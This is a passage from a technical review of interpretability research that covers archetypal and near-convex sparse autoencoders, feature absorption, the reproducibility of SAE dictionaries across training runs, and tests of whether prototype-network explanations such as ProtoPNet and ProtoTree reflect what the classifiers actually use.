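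In the 70-30 hexagon, the squared distances to the data add up to 22.5 for the true corners and 40 for the rival triangle, so a small λ favours the true corners. In the 70-15-15 triangle, both terms are zero at the three purest examples, so the method returns those examples for every λ.

Javadi and Montanari tested the method on the infrared spectra of caffeine, sucrose, lactose and the fat trioctanoin. They made 250 artificial mixtures, each with at least two of the substances, and tried to recover the four pure spectra. Ordinary NMF reconstructed the mixtures with very little error but produced inaccurate spectra. A method that assumes separability also produced inaccurate spectra. Their method recovered the spectra closely, and its errors approached zero as the noise did. However, in the noisy tests they chose λ to roughly minimise the distance from the true spectra, which is impossible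 for a network whose true concepts are unknown.

Near-convex archetypal analysis instead allows slightly negative weights. Each archetype is a sum of d candidate points, with weights that add up to one and can each go as low as −ε. De Handschutter and colleagues prove that this is the same as moving every candidate point away from the candidates' average by a factor of 1 + dε and then using ordinary weighted averages. The archetype is still an explicit combination of examples, but some now have negative weights. In the 70-15-15 example, ε = 3/11 is exactly enough to reach the true concepts. The archetype at (10, 0) is then 1.55 times its purest example minus 0.27 times each of the other two.

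The algorithm sets ε from the data, starting at 0.001 and doubling it as long as this reduces the error appreciably. This can work for the hexagon, where three archetypes inside the hull leave some error, but not for the 70-15-15 triangle, where the error is zero from the start.

De Handschutter and colleagues used artificial data to compare the method with minimum-volume fitting and with greedy selection of data points. The table gives the average angle between the true and fitted concepts for seven concepts in ten dimensions without noise. The angles are measured after subtracting the average of each vector's entries from that vector. The minimum-volume column shows the better of two settings.

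| Purity level | Near-convex | Minimum volume | Selected data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.0° | 11.0° | 27.1° |
| 0.8 | 0.7° | 3.1° | 13.3° |
| 0.9 | 0.4° | 0.7° | 5.6° |
| 1.0 | below 0.01° | below 0.01° | below 0.01° |

Real examples are the best choice when the data are separable, but by far the worst when they aren't. The near-convex method does surprisingly well at a purity of 0.7, but the codes in these data were nearly sparse, so most examples contained almost none of most concepts, which is far from the 70-15-15 case.

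At a purity of 0.8, noise equal to 5% of the size of the data raised the method's error from 0.7 to 11.4 degrees, slightly worse than minimum volume's 10.1. With 20 concepts in ten dimensions and no noise, the method's error was 11.5 degrees. De Handschutter and colleagues have no proof that its solution is unique.

### Free dictionaries merge concepts too

An unconstrained SAE could place an atom exactly along s, but its training may favour a merged atom. Suppose an activation is s + o, where s represents stripes and o represents an animal. The SAE can reconstruct it exactly with separate atoms for s and o, using two active codes that sum to 2. It can also do so with a single "striped animal" atom along s + o, scaled to length one, using one code of √2, or about 1.41. A penalty on the sum of the codes therefore favours the merged atom. In a TopK SAE, the merged atom leaves an active code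 available for another concept.

Separate atoms can be reused across combinations. If ten kinds of object appear both plain and striped, 11 atoms are enough to represent every object and the stripes, whereas one atom for each combination would take 20. A small dictionary may therefore separate concepts that a larger one merges.

Dorrell proves that, with enough atoms and a penalty on the sum of the codes, at least one of the best dictionaries gives every activation its own atom. Activations on the same ray from the SAE's constant offset can share an atom, which reduces the number needed. Each atom then points from the offset to real activations, so a free dictionary can become closely tied to examples without separating their concepts.

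Pure examples also help free dictionaries. Dorrell derives a condition that every locally optimal dictionary must meet. Concepts that each occur alone in at least one activation meet it if their directions are perpendicular, or if each concept is absent from at least half of the data. Concepts in a hierarchy do not meet it. For example, every labrador is a dog, so "labrador" never occurs without "dog", and training can improve on a dictionary that has an ordinary atom for each.

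One stable alternative is feature splitting, in which the dictionary drops "dog" and has one atom per breed. The other is feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, in which the general atom stops responding to inputs that a more specific atom covers. For example, an atom for words that start with S may not respond to "short" because the atom for "short" already includes the initial letter. A researcher reading the general atom's codes would then miss some words that start with S.

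Whether a concept occurs alone depends on the dataset. In an SAE trained on the language model GPT-2 Small, Dorrell found no violations among 14 million pairs of atoms on the SAE's training text. Violations did appear on French text, where an atom for French loan words, which is rarely active in English, was active whenever a certain grammatical atom was.

### The HiPACE experiments

The absorption threshold from *HiPACE*, λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1), also depends on whether concepts appear alone. Here λ is the penalty for each active atom, k is the number of active children and α is the length of each child's own component. When k = 1, there is no threshold because using the child's own atom gives a loss of λ, which is always lower than the parent atom's loss of λ + α². Absorption can therefore give a lower loss only when several children are active together.

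Zhang and colleagues first checked the formula on artificial families, with 30 combinations of family size and α². For each combination, they computed both costs on 20,000 samples and found the penalty at which the parent atom had the lower cost for half of the samples with two or more children. This penalty was always within 5.3% of the formula's prediction. The match is little more than a check of the arithmetic, because the formula follows from the same two costs and no SAE was involved. Trained TopK SAEs, which are a better test, switched to parent atoms near the predicted point in 12 of 16 cases. In the other four, all with families of 16, the dictionaries kept a parent atom alongside atoms for the children's own components.

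The main tests on a real model used publicly released TopK SAEs for Pythia-160m and families of words from the dictionary database WordNet. Zhang and colleagues preregistered the first test. They gave the SAE one word at a time and measured the share of words in each family whose most active atom was the most common one for that family. They predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower between this share and the family's threshold. The correlation was +0.41, and it was +0.49 when they repeated the test on the larger Pythia-410m. They attribute much of the failure to family size, because words in a small family share a top atom by chance more often.

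They then developed a different measure, which compares how well the dictionary's atoms match the parent direction with how well they match the child directions. They fixed this measure before testing new families. With family size held constant, its correlation with the threshold was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Randomly assembled families didn't reproduce this correlation. Adding the parent direction to the model's activations made words for the parent category more likely, but adding a child direction had the same median effect, so the experiment can't distinguish the two directions.

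None of this involved archetypal SAEs. Their reported collapse onto one top atom per family was assessed with the measure that had failed in the registered test. Family size can't explain a perfect score, since chance agreement in families of four to ten words would be at most a quarter. But the formula doesn't directly explain the collapse either, because the test presents single words, and for those the cost comparison favours child atoms.

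Zhang and colleagues don't report δ, the candidate points or the training settings for this SAE. They also don't report whether different families had different top atoms, which would distinguish absorption from an SAE that always uses the same atom. Brzozowski and Chung trained a working archetypal SAE on the same model, so training one doesn't inevitably fail. The collapse is a reason to check archetypal SAEs for absorption, but it is weak evidence that the hull constraint causes absorption.

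### Checking for mixed atoms

The easiest check is to refit the dictionary with several values of δ and plot the error. In the 70-30 hexagon, three archetypes leave some error at δ = 0 but none by δ = 3, when δ is large enough for them to reach the true corners. In the 70-15-15 triangle, the error is zero at every δ. An error that falls as δ grows can therefore mean that the hull is too tight, but the atoms may still be impure if the error stays flat.

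A falling curve could also result from the choice of candidate points. Fel and colleagues used cluster centres, which leave out the corners of the data, so a larger δ may only have made up for that. Repeating the fit at δ = 0 with many more candidate points would help separate the two explanations. If the error falls just as much, the centres were too coarse; otherwise, the missing directions may lie outside the data.

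Purer examples that were not used in fitting are a stronger test. A researcher who suspects that an atom mixes stripes with animals can make pictures of stripes on a blank background. In the 70-15-15 example, a new input with 90% of the second concept and 5% each of the others would be at (9, 0.5), 2.24 from the nearest point of the fitted triangle. This misfit could not be seen in the training data, where every example had an error of zero.

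An unusual picture can also land outside the hull for unrelated reasons, so the researcher should check that several purer examples lie in the same direction. When a concept can't occur alone, the researcher can use matched pairs instead. If the network adds the concepts "shirt" and "stripes", subtracting the activation for an image of a plain shirt from the activation for the same shirt with stripes leaves roughly the stripes. The researcher can then compare the atom with this difference.

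Synthetic mixtures let researchers measure the error directly, because the true concepts are known. Fel and colleagues' collage benchmark uses known objects, but it scores the codes rather than the directions of the atoms. A more direct test would add two known vectors to real activations, always together at first, and then let one appear alone in a growing share of the data. Researchers could then see how often that vector must appear alone before a method gives each vector its own atom.

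## Checking whether reruns give the same dictionary

Training an SAE involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that SAEs for the language model Llama 3 8B shared about 30% of their atoms when they differed only in random seed, as cited in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026). An atom that disappears in a rerun may reflect an accident of training more than anything in the network. Fel and colleagues presented the archetypal SAE mainly as a solution to this problem, but Brzozowski and Chung dispute that the method solves it.

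### Scoring two runs

The usual stability score pairs each atom of one dictionary with exactly one atom of the other and averages the cosines. If the atoms dᵢ and d′ᵢ have length one and each dictionary has k of them,

stability = max over π of (1/k) Σᵢ ⟨dᵢ, d′_π(i)⟩

where π ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. Some papers report one minus this score, as a distance.

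Suppose one run gives the atoms (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and another gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). Pairing them in this order gives cosines of 1 and 0.6, which average 0.8. The opposite pairing gives 0 and 0.8, which average 0.4. The stability is the higher average, 0.8.

A faster version compares each atom with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if two atoms share a neighbour. In the example, both atoms of the first run are closest to (1, 0), so the average rises to 0.9. In practice, the two rules often give similar results. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both on SAEs for the language model GPT-2, and the sets of matched atoms overlapped by 98%.

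A score of 0.5 can mean that half the atoms recur exactly and the other half are at right angles to their partners, or that every atom is 60 degrees from its partner. At the common cutoff of 0.7 for counting two atoms as the same, half the atoms recur in the first case and none in the second. Fel and colleagues interpret a score near 0.5 as half the concepts recurring, but only as a first approximation. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, removes the ambiguity by reporting the mean, the median and the share of pairs above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

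Either way, 0.5 is far above chance for atoms that are spread out evenly. If two dictionaries each contain 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the average cosine between an atom in one and its nearest neighbour in the other is about 0.12.

### The 2025 claim

In work presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, Fel and colleagues trained each method four times on the same data, changing only the seed. The table gives the results for DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms. It also lists the largest cosine between two atoms of the same dictionary and the stable rank, which is low when a few directions dominate the dictionary.

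| Method | Stability | Largest cosine within the dictionary | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with a penalty on the sum of the codes | 0.710 | 0.838 | 86.8 |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 0.728 | 141.6 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 0.560 | 128.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 0.999 | 5.4 |
| Convex factorization | 0.933 | 0.999 | 6.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 0.973 | 5.9 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE therefore seems to combine the stability of the older methods with the reconstruction quality of a TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues found a similar advantage on other image models, and stability stayed high when they loosened the hull constraint by raising δ.

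But Semi-NMF scores 0.925 in the same table with no constraint on where its atoms lie, which is a reason to doubt that the hull is responsible.

### A bound that doesn't limit the difference between reruns

Fel and colleagues support the claim with a theorem. Let A and A′ be two datasets with ‖A − A′‖ ≤ ε, and let D and D′ be dictionaries whose atoms are weighted averages of the rows of A and A′. Then

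‖D − D′‖ ≤ √k·ε + 2√k·min(‖A‖, ‖A′‖)

For a rerun on the same data, ε is zero and the bound becomes 2√k·‖A‖. If the data are n activations of length one, ‖A‖ equals √n. No average of these activations is longer than one, so two dictionaries in their hull can be at most 2√k apart. With 250 million activations, the theorem's bound is about 16,000 times this maximum, so it holds for any two dictionaries in the hull, however different they are.

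The bound is large because the proof allows the two runs to choose completely different mixing weights. If the weights were the same, only √k·ε would remain, which would be a useful guarantee against small changes in the data. But the theorem would need to show that reruns arrive at the same weights. The geometry of the hull doesn't ensure that reruns agree either, because the hull of centred activations contains atoms in every direction that the data span.

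### Runs that start from the same dictionary

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement between runs at the end of training, from what they call stabilization, where runs that start from different dictionaries grow more alike. Two runs can be stable without stabilization if they start from the same dictionary and change little.

This applies to the archetypal SAE as published, because every run starts its atoms at the same k-means centres. The encoder weights and batch order differ between runs, but the distance between any two runs' dictionaries is zero before training. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison start each run from a different random dictionary.

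To test for convergence, Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs on layer 6 of Pythia-160m and measured the distance between the dictionaries every 100 steps. They used 4,096 atoms, 20 of them active at a time, and 50 million tokens of text. They centred the activations and measured distance by nearest neighbours:

- Ordinary TopK SAEs with different random starts moved steadily closer and ended about 0.17 apart.
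- Archetypal SAEs with the usual shared start stayed at a distance of zero throughout, so the experiment could not show whether they would converge.
- Archetypal SAEs with random mixing weights and shifts started 0.88 apart and ended about 0.35 apart.

Archetypal runs converged, but they ended twice as far apart as ordinary runs. Brzozowski and Chung conclude that the hull constraint slows convergence in this setting.

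However, the random start may have put the archetypal SAE at a disadvantage. If the random weights were spread over most of the 4,096 centres, each mixture would have been short, because centred points largely cancel out. The shift would then have determined most of the atom's direction. The starting distance of 0.88 is about what unrelated random directions would give. Training would have had to concentrate the weights on a few centres again, whereas a free atom only has to change direction. A fairer test would give each run a different random selection from a larger set of centres.

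### Separating the start from the constraint

Brzozowski and Chung also ran two ablations using the example code that Fel and colleagues published. In one, they switched off the hull constraint but still started from the cluster centres. In the other, they started an ordinary TopK SAE from those centres. These are two ways of writing the same model, so their identical results count as one piece of evidence. The table gives the one-to-one distance between two runs, on DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits and on Pythia-160m.

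| Dictionary | Start | DINOv2, rabbits | Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free TopK | random, different in each run | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | shared cluster centres | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Free TopK | shared cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.112 |

Giving the free dictionary a shared start reduced the distance by 84% on DINOv2 and by 44% on Pythia. Adding the hull constraint to the same start made the runs less alike. This is strong evidence that the constraint isn't needed for a high stability score, and that both methods need the same kind of start for a fair comparison.

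The table does not include archetypal SAEs with different starts. The training curves cover this case for Pythia, but nothing covers it for images, where the original claim was made.

The table also conflicts with the flat curve. On the same Pythia layer, archetypal runs with a shared start ended 0.170 apart in the table but stayed at zero in the curve. The two experiments used different text, training lengths and distance measures, and Brzozowski and Chung don't say which of these explains the gap. They argue that δ keeps the runs together by limiting how far each atom can shift, but changes in the mixing weights can also move an atom a long way inside the hull.

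They tested only one image class and one language-model layer, and they did not rerun the main DINOv2 benchmark. They acknowledge that longer training might change the ranking, and they leave open whether the hull has other benefits. Fel and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply as of December 2026.

### Cosines between uncentred atoms

Brzozowski and Chung raise a separate problem with the score. If all activations share a large offset from the origin, atoms that stay near the data share it too, so they have high cosines even when they represent unrelated concepts. The points (10, 1) and (10, −1) from the earlier example have a cosine of 0.98, even though they point in opposite directions after the mean is subtracted.

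Uncentred cluster centres had an average cosine of 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2, and centring removes almost all of this similarity. The public code of Fel and colleagues has no standardization step, which therefore raises doubts about the published scores. The full benchmark may still have included the step, since the public notebook covers only a small example. Brzozowski and Chung also object to standardization for language models, because dividing each coordinate by its own spread gives special status to arbitrary coordinate axes.

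A short calculation suggests that the offset can't explain most of the reported stability. Suppose a common offset accounts for a share m of every atom's squared length, and two matched atoms have cosine c without it. Their measured cosine is then

m + (1 − m)c

With m = 0.30, a true score of 0.54 would appear as 0.68, well below 0.93. The published stable rank limits m further. m can't exceed the average cosine within a dictionary, and for atoms of equal length that average can't exceed one divided by the stable rank, which is 0.17 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. Removing an offset of that size would lower the SAE's score only from 0.93 to about 0.91. The shared start is therefore a much more likely explanation for the high score than the missing centring.

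### Near-duplicate atoms

Near-duplicate atoms can raise the score because each atom counts separately, even when several represent the same concept. Suppose two runs each have ten atoms. In each run, six are copies of one direction that both runs find, and the other four are at right angles to everything in the other run. The score is 0.6. If each run keeps only one of its copies, one of its five atoms recurs and the score falls to 0.2.

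In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) observed this effect while developing a dictionary method that optimises the codes for each activation instead of using an encoder. On the image model CLIP, a version without a penalty for similar atoms scored 0.85, but 5,564 of its 12,288 atoms were duplicates. Its score fell when they removed the duplicates. The full method, which includes the penalty, scored 0.78 and had one duplicate.

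A dictionary concentrated in a few dimensions can score highly for a similar reason. If two dictionaries each have 2,000 atoms pointing in random directions within the same six dimensions, an atom in one has an average cosine of about 0.95 with its nearest neighbour in the other, even though the dictionaries share only those dimensions.

In the DINOv2 table, every method with a stability above 0.9 has a stable rank below 7 and at least one pair of atoms with a cosine above 0.97. Duplicates may have produced these high scores, but the table doesn't show that they did, because the largest cosine describes only one pair. The archetypal dictionary is also far from six-dimensional. Its effective rank, which gives more weight to minor directions, is 310, compared with 372 for TopK. Recomputing the scores after merging near-duplicates would show how much they matter.

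### When a shared start is legitimate

A shared start is a legitimate way for two laboratories to get the same dictionary. Publishing the random seed or the trained dictionary would also work. But this kind of repeatability is no evidence that the atoms are real, because an SAE with a fixed, untrained random dictionary would also score a perfect 1.

Cluster centres are less arbitrary than a random seed because they come from the data. If k-means fits on separate samples produced the same centres, that would be evidence of structure in the activations. But k-means depends on its starting points, so researchers have to measure this agreement. Fel and colleagues report a similar trend in stability when they changed 5 or 10% of the dataset. For an archetypal SAE, such a test is informative only if researchers refit k-means on each version of the dataset.

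Starting runs from the same dictionary is appropriate for studying how atoms change. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) compares the atoms of a language model's SAE with those of the same model after it learns to process images. When the SAEs were retrained with another seed and data order, over 99.5% of the atoms had their best match at the same position in the list. Two independent dictionaries of 16,384 atoms would have about one such match, so these runs almost certainly shared a starting dictionary. The shared start makes each atom easy to follow, but the resulting average cosine of 0.93 shouldn't count as evidence of convergence.

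Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from several independent runs, removed duplicates, and started a new SAE from those that recurred most often. These atoms are a better-supported starting dictionary than the cluster centres because they had already recurred in separate runs. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and was more stable.

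### Which atoms recur

An average score hides large differences between atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each atom from one run had a match in the others, defined as an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the atoms recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

The atoms that rarely recurred were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and they often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable atoms. The share of unstable atoms fell with more training, but levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

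Instability also depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. With a penalty on the sum of the codes, fewer than 1% of the atoms were unstable, but the SAE explained only 83 to 86% of the variance. A TopK SAE with 64 active atoms explained 89%, but 10% of its atoms were unstable. Closer reconstruction may therefore come with a less stable dictionary.

Some of the disagreement may arise because runs divide the same subspace differently. Suppose one run represents a plane by the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another uses the same pair turned by 45 degrees. Each atom's cosine with its match in the other run is only 0.71, but both pairs span the same plane. In an artificial test by Gerasimov and colleagues, 80 true directions were spread over 32 dimensions and another 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 recurred in nearly every run, while those in the plane recurred about a quarter of the time. On GPT-2,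 the unstable atoms of different runs also lay in similar subspaces, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it for every atom.

Lim and colleagues found that crowded atoms in Pythia-70m dictionaries tended to be more reproducible than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected. They measured how crowded an atom is by its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In randomly chosen pairs of one stable and one unstable atom, the stable atom was more crowded 82% of the time. A classifier that combined crowding with five other measurements from a single run ranked such pairs correctly 87% of the time.

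Crowding might raise the chance of a false match, because each atom has many similar neighbors. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when matched atoms were active. The median correlation between an atom and its best match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Near-duplicates were also rare in these dictionaries. High similarity within an archetypal dictionary isn't necessarily a flaw, then, because closely packed atoms can be real, recurring features.

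### Fewer atoms and stricter matches

A method can also become more stable by learning fewer atoms. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70m. They counted an atom as shared only if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner, with both cosines above 0.7. The proportion of active atoms shared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

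However, the penalty eliminated about 90% of the atoms. With 40 active atoms per token, 1,699 of 16,384 remained. About 600 of these (35%) were shared, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. The number of reproducible atoms therefore roughly doubled, while the percentage rose more than tenfold. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 atoms would give similar results, but they haven't tested this.

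Two atoms with a high cosine can still do different things, because they can point in the same direction but be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and another image model, SigLIP. Li removed an atom's contribution from a layer, separately removed its match from another run, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half as large as the change from the original atom. The pass rate was 12% at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. When Li shuffled the matches, no pair passed.

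A formula from the same paper explains why the direction isn't enough. The squared difference between two atoms' contributions to the layer, relative to the original contribution, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the atoms' directions, ρ is the cosine between their codes across inputs, and r is the ratio of the codes' sizes. Two atoms with the same direction (c = 1) and equally large codes (r = 1) still differ by 0.4 if ρ is 0.8. A pair can meet Li's limit of 0.25 only if c is at least 0.87, so the common cutoff of 0.7 for c is too lenient for replacing one atom with its match.

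High agreement can still be useful evidence when the runs start separately. In Choi and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. A shared start could raise agreement without improving recovery, so this result isn't evidence for archetypal SAEs as published.

### A test protocol

Existing studies often vary only one source of randomness. Gerasimov and colleagues and Lim and colleagues changed the starting weights but kept the data in the same order, which probably made their runs easier to match. The archetypal comparison changed the order but kept the starting dictionary. A more complete test would proceed as follows:

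1. Subtract the mean activation before fitting, and report the average cosine between cluster centres before and after. Treat every method in the same way.
2. Train one group of runs that differ only in their starting dictionary, another that differ only in batch order, and a third that use separate samples of the data. Refit k-means for each sample. Then vary everything at once.
3. Test free and hull-constrained dictionaries with each kind of start, so that the effect of the constraint can be separated from that of the start.
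4. Plot the distance between runs from the first step. A curve that starts high and falls shows convergence. If it starts at zero, it can only show whether the runs drift apart.
5. Remove inactive atoms and merge near-duplicates, then report the mean and median cosine, the share of pairs above several cutoffs, and the number of atoms that recur.
6. Repeat the test on a network with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stability collapsed on such a network even though automated labels for its atoms still scored well. If an archetypal SAE stays stable there, its stability can't be evidence of anything the network learned.
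7. For atoms that support an important conclusion, compare their codes across runs and the effects of removing them.

Three runs may be enough to compare average scores, but they are too few to tell whether an individual atom is stable. If an atom found in one run recurs in half of all runs, it has a one in four chance of appearing in both of the other two and looking stable.

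## Testing whether the example shown explains the model

A prototype or atom that recurs in every run can still have a misleading example. For instance, a photograph of a wing may illustrate a prototype that responds to the wing's colour or to the branch behind it. Most tests of this problem use ProtoPNet and its successors. These classifiers show matching training patches as the explanation for each prediction, so researchers can compare that explanation with what the network does.

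### Similar to the network and similar to people

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that people can understand such an explanation only if the network matches all the patches that look alike to people and no others. They tested each half of this condition with an experiment on the CUB bird photographs.

For the first, they took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as a head prototype that matched the bird's head. They then used gradient descent to find a small change to the pixels that raised the prototype's similarity somewhere else and lowered it at the original place. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for people to see. In one example, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score than its original match to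 the head. The network still classified the altered photographs correctly, so a user would see a correct classification explained by an absurd match.

Hoffmann and colleagues measured how often this works on 200 photographs, trying the five best-matching prototypes for each. At least one of the five moved in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and in 93% with ResNet-34, though the rate for a single prototype may be much lower. Small, deliberate changes to an image also fool ordinary classifiers, and they reduced the accuracy of these two ProtoPNets to zero when aimed at the predicted class. The experiment therefore shows that the explanations are about as fragile as the predictions, but not that they are wrong for unaltered photographs.

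The second experiment needs no attacker. JPEG compression leaves faint traces in a picture that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed all the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species to 20% quality and left the other 100 species alone, as might happen when data come from different sources. They trained ProtoPNets on this mixture and tested them with and without the compression. They also tried a remedy, which was to compress every training photograph with a probability of 50%, whatever its species. The table shows accuracy in percent:

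| Backbone | Test photographs compressed as in training | No compression | With the remedy, compressed | With the remedy, no compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 74.6 | 76.3 |

Only half of the species differ between the first two test sets, so accuracy on those species must have fallen by about 63 to 72 points. The networks had evidently learned to use compression as a clue to the species. Their explanations showed plausible matches between parts of birds but gave no sign of the compression. When Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression from their example photographs, the scores of the best-matching prototypes dropped sharply and other prototypes took their place.

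This result is more worrying than the first because such a hidden clue can arise by accident. Each prototype was a real training patch that contained the clue, but a person looking at it would have noticed only the bird.

The remedy closed the gap because compression no longer carried information about the species. It also made the similarity scores much steadier, though not completely so. But it only helps against a clue the researcher already suspects. For the first experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues trained the networks on adversarially altered photographs, which cut the success rates to 34% and 27%. Accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34. They describe their findings as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

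### Cars as prototypes for birds

*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) showed that a bird classifier can keep most of its accuracy when its prototypes are patches of cars. In the smallest of three versions of ProtoViT, a vision-transformer design, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 77.8%. In the other two, it fell from 87.2% to 85.7% and from 86.1% to 83.6%. In one correct prediction, the most important evidence was a match between a bird's eye and a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of a possible 4. Another prototype matched black wings with black car doors.

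Each of these prototypes is the activation of a real photograph, so it is tied to data as strictly as possible. Car patches can still replace bird patches because the classifier uses only a prototype's position in activation space, where a car patch can lie close to a bird patch. The black car doors suggest that the wing prototype depended heavily on colour. A reader shown the original bird patch would probably have thought the wing's shape mattered too.

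These models show that high accuracy is no evidence that the examples explain the predictions. Someone had to alter the models deliberately, though, so ordinary prototypes may be less misleading.

PIP-Net has no stored prototypes to replace, but Baniecki and Biecek tampered with it in another way. Their altered classifiers for skin lesions changed the diagnosis for 82 to 91% of the pictures that contained a small added mark, while the explanations changed little. Baniecki and Biecek expect such tampering to be easier to notice in concept bottleneck models, which learn each concept from labelled examples, so each concept has a name that people can compare with the picture.

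### Whether the highlighted patch produced the score

ProtoPNet computes a 7-by-7 grid of similarities for each prototype. To show where the prototype matched, it enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest values. This assumes each cell describes only the part of the photograph beneath it. But every convolutional layer mixes information from neighbouring cells, so a cell in a late layer can depend on the whole photograph.

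Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured the effect of everything outside the box. For each test photograph, they took the best-matching prototype and searched for changes outside its box that would lower its score. If the box contained everything that the prototype responds to, no such change could have any effect. They tested four designs on the CUB birds, including TesNet, which measures similarity by projecting a patch onto the prototype instead of by distance:

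| Model | Average fall in the prototype's score | Accuracy before the change | Accuracy after the change | Fall in score with modified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% | 1.7% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% | 8.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% | 1.7% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% | 0.1% |

These falls are close to a worst case, because an algorithm searched for the most harmful changes. The designs are also hard to rank, because each computes similarity with a different formula, so the same shift in an activation can produce different percentages. For example, ProtoTree's score fell by only 6.5%, but its accuracy fell by 12 points, the most of any design.

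The modified training hides random rectangles in the training photographs. For every design except TesNet, it also adds a penalty if a prototype's similarity grid changes when the input contains only the highlighted region. This made ProtoPNet's boxes far more trustworthy without lowering its accuracy on unaltered photographs, although the penalty adds about 40% to the training time. It helped ProtoPool much less. Sacha and colleagues suggest this is because ProtoPool's similarity function already favours prototypes that match one small region.

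In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested the inside of the highlighted region instead. They deleted the most strongly highlighted pixels, up to 2% of the photograph, and measured how much of the prototype's similarity score remained. If the highlight is good, the score should drop to a small fraction of its original value. With ProtoTree's usual highlights on its bird prototypes, an average of 98% remained, so the highlighted pixels barely affected the score.

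Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which traces the score backwards through the network's layers to the pixels, reduced the average to about 77%. The difference was smaller for a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, at 39% for the usual highlights and 31% for PRP. That model's photographs were cropped to the bird, so even a poor highlight was likely to land on something relevant.

An inaccurate highlight can make a classifier look biased when it isn't. With the usual method, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matching test patches seemed to lie almost entirely on the background. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5%. A researcher who trusted the usual highlights could have wrongly rejected the model for relying on branches and sky.

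PRP doesn't solve the problem for every design. When Schlinge and colleagues added noise outside the regions that PRP highlights, the results were mixed, and PIP-Net's highlights were the most reliable. Even a correct location doesn't show which property of the patch matters. Xu-Darme and colleagues concede that people can see no resemblance between some of the patches their networks treat as similar.

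### Whether a prototype stays on one part

If a prototype stands for a bird's head, it should match the head in every photograph of the species. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, turned this into two scores, using CUB's labels for the positions of 15 body parts:

1. Place a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the point where the prototype matches best, and list the labelled parts inside it.
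2. Repeat this for all test photographs of the prototype's species. The prototype is consistent if some part lies in the box in at least 80% of them. The consistency score is the share of prototypes that pass.
3. Add random noise to the photographs and list the parts again. The stability score is the share of photographs in which the list stays the same, averaged over the prototypes.

This stability concerns changes to the input, unlike the stability between training runs in the previous section. The table gives results in percent for a ResNet-34 backbone. In Deformable ProtoPNet, each prototype has several pieces that can move relative to one another.

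| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 | 70.1 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 80.3 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 57.0 | 81.1 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 82.8 |
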